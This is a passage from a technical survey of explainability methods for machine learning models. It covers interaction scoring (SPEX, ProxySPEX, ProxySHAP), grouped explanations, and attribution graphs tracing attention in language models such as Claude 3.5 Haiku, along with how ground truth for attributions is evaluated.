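In their comparison of methods, Kang and colleagues could run Faith-Shap on inputs of up to 63 features when scoring pairs, 31 when scoring triples and 15 when scoring sets of four. The Shapley-Taylor index did not finish within thirty minutes on their two question-answering tasks. Scoring interactions in longer inputs therefore requires an assumption about which sets are likely to matter.

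### SPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX for inputs of up to about 1,000 features. They assume that only a few interactions have much influence on the output, which lets SPEX search for them without checking every possible interaction.

SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients rather than dividends. Every set T has one coefficient, F(T), and the value function is the sum of all the coefficients with changing signs:

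v(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of features in both S and T) × F(T), summed over all sets T

For the invented outputs of "never fails", the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for the pair. If the analyst keeps only "never", the coefficients of "never" and of the pair change sign, and the sum is 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25 − 1.75 = −1, which matches the output for "never" alone. The pair's dividend is four times its coefficient, or 7.

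Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients because noise affects them less than it affects dividends. Each coefficient is an average over all the outputs with various signs, so small errors in the outputs stay small. A dividend adds and subtracts outputs without averaging, so the errors can build up. Kang and colleagues say an earlier method that searched for dividends directly failed in practice for this reason. They can then convert the Fourier coefficients into dividends or any of the Shapley-type indices.

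SPEX starts by generating a block of 256 masks, which are all the possible combinations of eight random patterns. It queries the model on each mask and computes a small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. In effect, this sorts all the coefficients that SPEX is meant to find into 256 bins, with many in each, and gives only the total of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one large coefficient, and the totals of those bins will be close to the values of their large coefficients.

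The total doesn't show which set of features the coefficient belongs to. To find out, SPEX runs the block again with certain features flipped, masking them where it kept them before and vice versa. The bin's total changes sign if an odd number of the flipped features belong to the set. Flipping the features one at a time would identify the set, but 100 features would take 100 more runs of the block.

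SPEX needs only 40 more runs because it flips groups of features chosen with an error-correcting code. Engineers use such codes to recover messages from noisy channels. Here the message is the list of features in the set, and the pattern of sign changes encodes it. The default code can identify a set of up to five features. In the basic version, it also tolerates wrong signs as long as the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the set is at most five. Large sets are therefore harder to find when the outputs are noisy.

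If two large coefficients share a bin, their signs get mixed up and decoding may fail. SPEX therefore uses three blocks with different random patterns, since two coefficients that share a bin in one block will probably be in separate bins in another. When the software identifies a coefficient, it subtracts it from the bins in all three blocks, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It repeats this until it can't find any more coefficients.

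For 100 features, the default settings require 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, which take over five minutes at 10 milliseconds each. The query count rises slowly with the number of features, reaching 43,008 for almost 2,000. Using smaller blocks of 64 masks reduces the count for 100 features to 7,872.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify sentiment. They also tested it on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The features were sentences in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and words in DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting. For the questions, the value function measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

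R² measures fit as the share of the variation across random masks that a surrogate explains. The table compares SPEX with the better of two linear surrogates, one of which was LIME fitted with LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The last column gives the best result from methods that list every interaction up to a certain order, in the cases where those methods could run.

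| Task | Features | SPEX | Best linear surrogate | Best exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA | 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

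SPEX beat the linear surrogates at every input length, but its lead was smaller for the longest inputs. On the question-answering tasks, it often left a third or more of the variation unexplained. KernelSHAP's scores had a negative R² in most groups, which means they predicted the outputs worse than always guessing the average would. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, since Shapley values only have to add up to the right total.

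### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features, somewhat fewer than its default settings imply. Their own method gives equally faithful explanations with roughly a tenth of the queries. That is close to the 2,248 queries KernelSHAP uses by default for 100 features, so scoring interactions at this input length need not take more queries than scoring features individually.

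A further assumption, called hierarchy, reduces the computation needed. If a set of features has a large coefficient, many of its smaller subsets should too. Decision trees are good at finding this structure because they grow one split at a time. A tree will usually split on "fails" below a split on "never" only if splitting on "never" was already useful.

The analyst masks the input at random, keeping each feature with probability one half, and records the model's outputs. The analyst then fits gradient-boosted trees to these results. These are a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees serve as a surrogate for the model, and the software computes their Fourier coefficients from the splits without querying the model again.

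For "never fails", suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". At each split, the software takes half the sum of the two branches and half their difference, masked minus kept. Where "never" is masked, the outputs are 1 without "fails" and −2 with it, so half the sum is −0.5 and half the difference is 1.5. Where "never" is kept, the outputs are −1 and 3, which give 1 and −2. Combining the two halves of the tree the same way gives the coefficients from earlier, which are (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25 for the empty set, (−0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.75 for "never", (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25 for "fails" and (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 for the pair.

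A large collection of trees can have a huge number of coefficients, so Butler and colleagues keep only the largest ones. About 200 predicted the outputs almost as well as the full set. They can also refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if that improves the predictions.

The ProxySPEX experiments used film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and pairs of images and captions with 60 to 85 patches and words. The image model was CLIP, which measures how well a caption matches a picture. Each test used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 queries for 100 features and 5,000 to 20,000 for 300.

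Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than LASSO's. The gap widened with more queries because LASSO stopped improving, as expected of a surrogate with no interaction terms. With the same small numbers of queries, SPEX often did worse than LASSO. ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX in about a third of the time on the film reviews and about a fifth on the images.

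### Hierarchy and random masks

The direct evidence for hierarchy is limited. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its surrogates reached an R² above 0.9, then examined the largest coefficients. For each set of features with one of these coefficients, they checked what fraction of the subsets formed by removing one feature also had coefficients among the largest. The fraction averaged above 80 per cent.

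This average can be high even if the interactions are not very hierarchical, because it also counts single features, which get the full score whenever the empty set is on the list. In an illustrative example from Butler and colleagues, the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, feature 1, feature 2 and the pair of features 1 and 3. The average is 7/8, even though the only interaction has just one of its two features on the list. A stricter measure, which requires all of a set's smaller subsets to be on the list, gave lower values as the list grew, though Butler and colleagues still consider these values strong support for hierarchy.

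The coefficients also came from SPEX rather than directly from the models, and SPEX finds small sets more easily than large ones. It could miss a large set whose smaller subsets have no effect, and such a set would be evidence against hierarchy. The high R² limits how much SPEX can have missed, at least on randomly masked inputs.

The method works better when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that smaller sets of the interacting features also have effects. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random sets of five features, with no coefficients for the smaller sets inside them, and the trees fitted it poorly. XOR shows why such functions are hard to fit, because splitting on either feature alone leaves the average output unchanged, so the first split doesn't improve the fit. An analyst can detect such a failure by checking R² on masks that were not used to train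 the trees.

A high R² for SPEX or ProxySPEX shows that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour well on text with about half its words removed, which the model never sees in normal use. If each word of a 300-word review has an even chance of being kept, nearly every masked version keeps between 124 and 176 words. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate can predict the effect of removing one word from an intact review.

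Random masks also make interactions among many features look unimportant. Suppose ten words raise the output by 1, but only when all ten are present, which happens in one of 1,024 random masks. A single word with the same effect is present in half of the masks and accounts for about 256 times as much of the variation. The ten-word interaction would have almost no influence on R² even if it decided the prediction for the full text. The finding that most large interactions involve fewer than five features may therefore be partly a result of the masks.

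Tests that remove features from the intact input are closer to normal use. Kang and colleagues used each surrogate to predict which features would change the output most if removed, then removed them and queried the model. On long inputs, the features chosen using SPEX were more influential than those chosen using the linear methods. In a similar test, removing the features chosen using ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those chosen using LASSO. These results show that the interactions help identify influential features, but not that every reported interaction is real.

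### Faster estimates of Shapley interactions

ProxySPEX extracts Fourier coefficients from its trees, and the work grows exponentially with the trees' depth. ProxySHAP, the tree-based method by Thies and colleagues, avoids this by extending TreeSHAP's leaf formula from single features to Shapley and other interaction indices. A set of features can have a non-zero score only if they all appear on the same path from the top of a tree to a leaf. A path with six different features therefore has only 15 pairs to score, however many features the input has.

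Thies and colleagues compared the estimates with exact or independently calculated values on most of their 54 datasets. ProxySHAP usually had smaller errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which could favour a surrogate of the same type, but ProxySHAP also did well on neural networks and artificial functions.

The sampling correction to the trees' scores is less reliable for interactions because it can become much noisier as the sets grow. The upper limit on its variance is proportional to

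n^(k − 1) / (number of queries)

for sets of k features, where k is at least 2 and n is the number of features in the input. With 100 features, the numerator is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for sets of five. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than the numerator.

The researchers also explained CLIP's output for 200 pairs of images and captions, each with about 60 to 72 features. They had no exact values to compare with, so they judged the explanations by adding and removing features in order of importance. ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the computing time. The correction made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the results.

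### Scoring groups instead

Another approach is to divide the prediction among groups of features. You and colleagues use this in their theorem to reduce insertion and deletion errors to zero. A group's score counts only while all its members are present, so it is added when the last member is inserted into a blank input and lost when the first member is deleted from the full input.

For "never fails", the group scores are −2 for "never", −3 for "fails" and 7 for the two words together. Deleting "never" removes the −2 and the 7, so the output falls by 5, from 3 to −2. These scores are the Harsanyi dividends again. The theorem therefore applies to any function of kept and masked features, but some functions of 20 features need about a million groups, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right groups.

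Weiqiu You and colleagues built the Sum-of-Parts model, which adds two trainable parts to an existing network to learn useful groups of features. One part selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20 per cent of the input. The original network, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group alone. The other part gives each group a weight, often zero, and the final output is the weighted sum of the group predictions.

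The model computes its output as exactly this weighted sum, so no one has to estimate the sum afterwards. But the zero-error theorem does not automatically apply to the trained model, because the model selects its groups and weights anew for each input. Deleting a feature can change both, so the old scores may not predict the new output. The explanation also covers only whole groups. In a picture with 196 patches, a group has about 39, and its score does not describe how the original network combines them.

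Sum-of-Parts also makes more mistakes than the original network. The error rate rose from 9.7 to 26.7 per cent on photographs from ImageNet-S and from 31.8 to 36.6 per cent on a reading-comprehension task. The average squared error in predicting two cosmological quantities from maps of matter in the universe rose from 0.009 to 0.025. Sum-of-Parts still had the lowest error, or tied for it, among the 15 self-explaining models in the comparison, many of which used only the top-scoring features from an attribution method. Users therefore have to accept a less accurate model if they want an exact breakdown of its predictions instead of an approximate explanation of the original network.

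The groups can be useful to experts. Cosmologists working with You and colleagues recognised two known structures in the groups from the matter maps: large regions with little matter, called voids, and dense clusters. Voids contributed 50.7 per cent on average to predictions of the overall density of matter, compared with 34.0 per cent for clusters. Earlier research had also found that voids were the most important structures in maps with little noise.

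Mehrotra and colleagues look for groups of pixels without changing the model's predictions, except by smoothing its ReLU functions. Their method, H-Sets, uses a segmentation program to divide the photograph into regions and starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region. It adds pixels whose second derivative with the starting pixel is above a threshold, then continues from those pixels until the group reaches a maximum size. It builds five groups by default.

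H-Sets relies on the principle that if several features interact, so do all the smaller sets of them. This holds for a function as a whole but not necessarily at one input. For example, the second derivative of the product abc with respect to a and b is c, so it is zero when c is zero, even though all three features still interact. H-Sets can therefore miss interactions in the photograph being explained. Mehrotra and colleagues also define the threshold to admit only positive second derivatives, which excludes interactions between redundant features, such as the inputs to OR.

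To score a group, H-Sets measures how quickly the output changes when all the group's pixels move together from their baseline values towards their actual ones. It averages this rate along the path used by Integrated Gradients and repeats the calculation for random subsets of the group. The score combines the pixels' separate effects with their interaction, so it can't be used to tell how much of the group's influence is due to interaction. For example, the additive function 3a + 2b has no interaction between a and b, but the pair would still get a positive score. The method also takes absolute values, so the score doesn't distinguish a group that counts against the class from one that supports it.

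### Reading 200 coefficients

An attribution for a 300-word review is much easier to show than a ProxySPEX explanation, even though the attribution has 300 scores and the explanation may have only 200 coefficients. Each score belongs to one word, so software can colour that word by its score. A coefficient may belong to several words in different sentences, and the same word may appear in dozens of coefficients, some positive and some negative. A grid with a row and a column for every feature can show all the pairs, but not larger sets.

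A Fourier coefficient is also hard to interpret, because its contribution changes sign depending on whether the number of kept features is odd or even. Dividends are easier to interpret, but there may be more of them. Converting one Fourier coefficient for a set of five features produces non-zero dividends for all 31 non-empty subsets of that set.

Researchers usually show only the strongest interactions. Kang and colleagues print the text and highlight the words of an interaction in green if it supports the output and red if it counts against it. In one example, they use a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. KernelSHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among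 both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

They also ran the puzzle on a small Llama model, which was right only 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about the physical strain that pulling the lever could cause. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though it gives a further reason for the correct answer. This check is useful because the prompt is readable rather than randomly masked, but it covers only one puzzle.

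For images, Kang and colleagues highlight the patches in each interaction. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, the dog and the ball interacted positively, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively because they were partly redundant. You and colleagues show a separate copy of the photograph for each group, with the unused patches hatched out. Mehrotra and colleagues merge their groups into a single heatmap, which is easy to read but doesn't show which pixels belong together.

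Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Both groups call for better visualisation, but neither reports testing its displays on people. Kang and colleagues compared the strongest interactions in HotpotQA with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX matched the marked sentences more closely than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did, and in one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The comparison doesn't test whether a reader would understand the model better.

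The Sum-of-Parts paper includes a human evaluation based on a standard task, in which people use explanations to try to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The participants saw groups of image patches, which are much closer to an ordinary heatmap than a list of 200 positive and negative coefficients is.

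## Does attribution inside the model recover interactions?

The methods described so far infer interactions from changes in the output. To produce an interaction, the network must combine signals from different features in an operation that does more than add them. Researchers can look for that operation by scoring parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

In a transformer, every token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process each token's stream separately, using units called neurons. An analyst can score heads, neurons or learned features, which are patterns across many neurons.

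### Masking attention heads

The simplest approach is to mask parts of the network as if they were words. Butler and colleagues did this with ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, masking attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They used 231 multiple-choice US history questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and their value function was the model's accuracy on 120 of them with only some of the heads switched on.

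They studied three groups of layers (1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they tried 5,000 random sets of heads, setting the other heads' outputs to zero and scaling up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate. This took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor.

They then fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO, which has no interaction terms, and used each to choose which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO at every pruning level tested. But with so few questions, an accuracy of 60 per cent has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

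Interactions accounted for a much larger share of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The experiment creates some of these, because the scaling means that masking one head changes the influence of all the others in its layer. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't explain the increase by itself, but it makes the size of the interactions harder to interpret. The results also don't show what information the heads exchange.

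### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the signals inside the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic build these graphs. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using learned features. The transcoder has millions of features, but only a few are active at a time. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

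For one prompt, the nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active learned features, the likely outputs, and error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLPs. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the change in t's input when a(s) rises by one. This is gradient times input, applied between parts of the network. The edges into a learned feature add up to its total input, and the learned feature is active only if this total exceeds a threshold.

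The threshold allows a learned feature to represent an interaction. Suppose two learned features each contribute 1 to a third when they are active. If the third has a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both are active, as in AND. With a threshold of 0.5, either is enough, as in OR. Both edges are 1 in each case, so a reader needs the threshold, or an experiment, to tell AND from OR.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, that responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promoted answers ending in 5. The interaction between the two digits therefore has its own nodes in the graph. When the researchers suppressed the learned features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for the 9 gave 91, rather than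 the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so they caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

### Frozen attention

The edges are linear only because the software fixes the attention patterns, and the numbers that normalisation layers divide activations by, at their values for the prompt. Attention patterns are the weights each head uses to add up information from different tokens. Normally both the weights and the information depend on the input, but with the weights fixed, a head's output is linear in the information.

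Researchers have used the same approach on other types of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a diffusion model. Both papers also hold the attention patterns fixed.

The graph therefore leaves out any effect a learned feature has by changing where a head gets its information. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show why the model drew on that word rather than another. The experiments in *Circuit Tracing* couldn't show this either, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed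 in them.

### Pairs of learned features

To fill this gap, Kamath and colleagues break down the attention score, the number from which a head calculates its attention pattern. The head computes a query from the token that receives information and a key from each token that could supply it. The score is

score = x(q) · W · x(k)

where x(q) and x(k) are the residual streams of the two tokens and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Sparse autoencoders, another type of network for finding learned features, split each stream into a sum of learned features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives a term for every pair, with one member from the query side and one from the key side.

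In a longer version of the prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku completes the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two pairs of learned features contributed strongly to the relevant scores. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the calculation. Each entry is the product of the two activations, shown in brackets, and a weight from W.

| Query side | Key side: word after "Mary" (1) | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
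|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

The score is 4 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 9. Removing "Mary" from the query side deletes the top row, which lowers the score by 5. Removing "word after 'Mary'" from the key side deletes the left column, which also lowers it by 5. Removing both lowers it by 6 rather than 10, because the row and column share the entry of 4, which is the pair's interaction.

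If only one of the four learned features is active, every product is zero, so the score of 9 consists entirely of interactions. Shapley values would divide each entry equally between its two features, giving the four features 2.5, 2, 2.5 and 2. A table with the entries 1, 4, 4 and 0 would produce the same values, even though its strongest pairs are the other two. In a real head, a learned feature can also pair with the constant on the other side, producing a term that depends on that feature alone.

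Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult when an edge spans several layers, because the number of possible paths multiplies. With 32 heads per layer, there are 32,768 ways to pass through one head in each of three layers. They avoid the problem by placing learned features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, and those edges may describe only the prompt being analyzed.

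### Case studies

In the clearest example of an interaction, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The answer depends on whether the colour and the fruit match. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads whose scores rose with banana–yellow and fell with banana–red, and another group with the opposite pattern. When they strengthened a learned feature for "red" and weakened one for "yellow" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

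In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Weakening the aunt-and-uncle response on the key side made the model predict generic aunt names. The researchers had to weaken it in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When they fixed the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Such compensation would be a redundancy between heads, as in OR, which a list of pairs within one head does not show.

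When Haiku gives the French opposite of "petit" (small), some heads depend on learned features for "opposite". Suppressing these features led the model to predict words such as "faible" (weak) instead of "grand" (large). On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads responded to learned features that marked the correct answer. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model computed those features, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

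The score also doesn't determine the attention pattern by itself. A function called softmax turns the scores for all the tokens into shares that add up to 1. A token with a score of 9 gets almost all the attention if the only other token scores 0, but only half if the other token also scores 9. The method lists the pairs for every token, but a person has to work out which of the other tokens mattered. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of word position for future work, although it should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

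### Methods without a replacement model

Several methods from 2026 trace attention without training another network. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026) use a standard matrix decomposition to split W into paired directions, one for the query and one for the key. They measure what each earlier part of the network contributes along each direction, then score these contributions with Integrated Gradients, applied to the output of the softmax so that the scores account for competing tokens. They then remove the highest-scoring contributions until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold.

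They tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the correct next word is "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, one attention head helped copy the correct name whichever name came first, but the signals it received depended on the order. Scoring whole heads would miss this difference. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output, so it leaves out interactions that arise inside MLPs.

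Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a property and compare keys that match the query in that property with keys that don't. This isolates the directions an attention head uses for the property. They tested Llama 3.1-8B on prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask where one object is. Part of the attention score depended on the object's identity and part on its place in the list. Changing both parts shifted most of the attention to a different box. The method also shows how much of the score the chosen properties leave unexplained, but it can't discover properties that nobody thought to test.

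*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit back through both attention heads and MLPs in a single forward pass. On the same kind of sentence, the correct name received the highest score in 97 per cent of prompts for GPT-2 Small. The method also lists the paths the credit took. But credit for an attention score has to go to the query, the key or both, and that choice is as arbitrary as dividing the 7 between "never" and "fails". One version treats the query as fixed, while another divides the credit equally among the query, the key and the information the head moves.

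### Costs and errors of replacement models

Masking words requires no training or access to the model's weights, and it can reveal that "banana" and "yellow" interact. The graphs can also describe where and how they interact, but only for someone who has the weights and a suitable set of learned features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training a transcoder can require significant cost and effort, although people can then use it for many prompts.

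The transcoder is also only an approximation. The largest one for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded any where the original model's prediction was wrong or very confident. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7 per cent.

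The error terms restore the exact output for the prompt being explained, but the graph doesn't show what caused them. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61 per cent of the influence on the output starts at the input tokens and the rest starts at error terms.

The two models could produce the same outputs in different ways, so Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects. The influence of one learned feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off.

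Even after the software removes the less important nodes, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph explains.

Changing the model can also make the graphs simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens were needed to account for 90 per cent of the attribution than in the original model. As with Sum-of-Parts, the graphs explain the modified model rather than the original.

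People also have to label the learned features, usually by looking at texts that activate them. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and grouped related learned features by hand because no automated method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

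Signals still need labels even without the replacement model. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals and then judge whether the descriptions fitted new examples. By their statistical test, the descriptions worked better than chance for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest model tested.

A label can also be too narrow. One learned feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They kept it in the group because it was relevant in that prompt, but a reader who sees only the label would not know about its other uses. The claim that a head matches "banana" with "yellow" relies on two such labels, so it can be wrong even if the software calculated the pair's contribution correctly.

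## Is there a ground truth, and do attributions match it?

Checking whether an attribution is right requires a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have used either how much each feature changes the model's output, how much information each feature carries about the label, or which features people consider relevant. An attribution can match one of these and contradict the others.

### Output, label and human judgement

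A feature's effect on the output depends only on the model. If a network recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a correct attribution highlights the watermark, even though it has nothing to do with horses. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish a feature's effect on the model's output from what produced the labels in the data. They say that most tests of attribution methods are about the model.

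Whether a feature carries information about the label depends on the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that many developers and users expect high-scoring features to carry such information. Wilming and colleagues (2022) proposed requiring this, so that a feature could count as important only if it had a statistical association with the label.

But a model may need a feature that has no such association. Suppose a model correctly computes the load on a truck as a − b, where a is the total weight and b is the truck's empty weight. If heavy trucks carry the same loads on average as light ones, b alone doesn't help predict the load. Statisticians call a feature like b a suppressor, because it helps only by canceling unwanted variation in another feature.

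If the average truck weighs 8 tonnes empty and carries 6 tonnes, the baseline is (14, 8). A truck that weighs 10 tonnes empty and carries 5 tonnes gives the input (15, 10). The scores are 15 − 14 = 1 for the total weight and −(10 − 8) = −2 for the empty weight. They sum to −1, the difference between this truck's load and the average load.

The suppressor, empty weight, has the score with the larger magnitude, −2, although its score should be zero under Wilming's requirement. The −2 is right for an engineer who wants to know what happens if someone enters the wrong empty weight, but it would mislead a researcher looking for signs of heavy loads. Inferring masked values from the kept feature does not remove the conflict. If loads and empty weights are normally distributed with equal spread, the Shapley values become −0.25 for the total weight and −0.75 for the empty weight.

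The requirement also treats each feature in isolation. Once the total weight is known, the empty weight determines the load exactly, so whether b is informative depends on which other features the model has. Similarly, a translucent watermark that appears equally often on cats and dogs doesn't indicate which animal is shown, but Clark and colleagues point out that a good network may use it to infer the picture underneath.

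The third kind of ground truth comes from human annotation. Rashid and colleagues, for example, compare the highest-scoring part of an image with an outline of the object. They divide the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The result measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the whole object and nothing else.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong. They trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods placed 94 to 96 per cent of the absolute scores on or just around the object. When some objects usually appeared on particular backgrounds, the share fell to between 50 and 53 per cent.

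Lee and colleagues think the drop occurred because the networks had learned to use the background. If they are right, a method that kept highlighting the object would have matched the annotation better but been less accurate about what the network used. Clark and colleagues similarly worry that, in medical images, a method tuned to highlight lesions that doctors have marked may miss features that the model uses but the doctors don't know about.

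### No single correct score for interactions

A model's exact formula does not always determine what the attribution scores should be. XAI-Units includes small networks that Lee and colleagues built by hand, so they know how each one works. In the interaction networks, a feature c changes the weight of another feature x. In the conflict networks, c cancels the effect of x. The table gives an example of each with invented numbers, where c is 1 and the baseline is zero. In the interaction example, x is 2, and its weight is 3 when c is 1 and 1 when c is 0. In the conflict example, x adds 6 to the output unless c is 1.

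| Scores for (x, c) | Interaction, output 6 | Conflict, output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask x first, then c | (6, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mask c first, then x | (2, 4) | (6, −6) |
| Shapley values | (4, 2) | (3, −3) |
| Correct answer in XAI-Units | (6, 0) | (6, −6) |

The scores in every row add up to the full difference from the baseline output, which is 0 in both examples. The XAI-Units answers correspond to masking x first for interactions and c first for conflicts. Each choice is defensible. For example, scores of (6, −6) reveal a conflict that (0, 0) would hide. But a method that always uses the same order can't match the answers for both types of model, and Shapley values, by definition, match neither.

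The baseline can also defeat the purpose of a test. One XAI-Units model is used to test whether methods give credit to a feature when its value of zero matters, such as a heart rate of zero. The correct score is the model's output minus its output with that feature set to the zero baseline, so the correct score is always zero when the feature is zero.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Few people know the formula of the model they want to explain, so tests often use the model's responses instead. For a deletion curve, the analyst masks the features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step. A fast drop suggests that the attribution found the important features. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and adds the features in the same order, so a fast rise suggests the same thing. The area under each curve summarizes it in a single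 number.

Attributions score better on these tests when they use the same masking as the test. For f = 3a + 2b again, the input (5, 6) gives an output of 27. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (15, 12), so the analyst deletes a first, but with the baseline (4, 3), they are (3, 6), so the analyst deletes b first.

| Order of deletion | Outputs when masking with (0, 0) | Outputs when masking with (4, 3) |
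|---|---|---|
| a first, from scores (15, 12) | 27, 12, 0 | 27, 24, 18 |
| b first, from scores (3, 6) | 27, 15, 0 | 27, 21, 18 |

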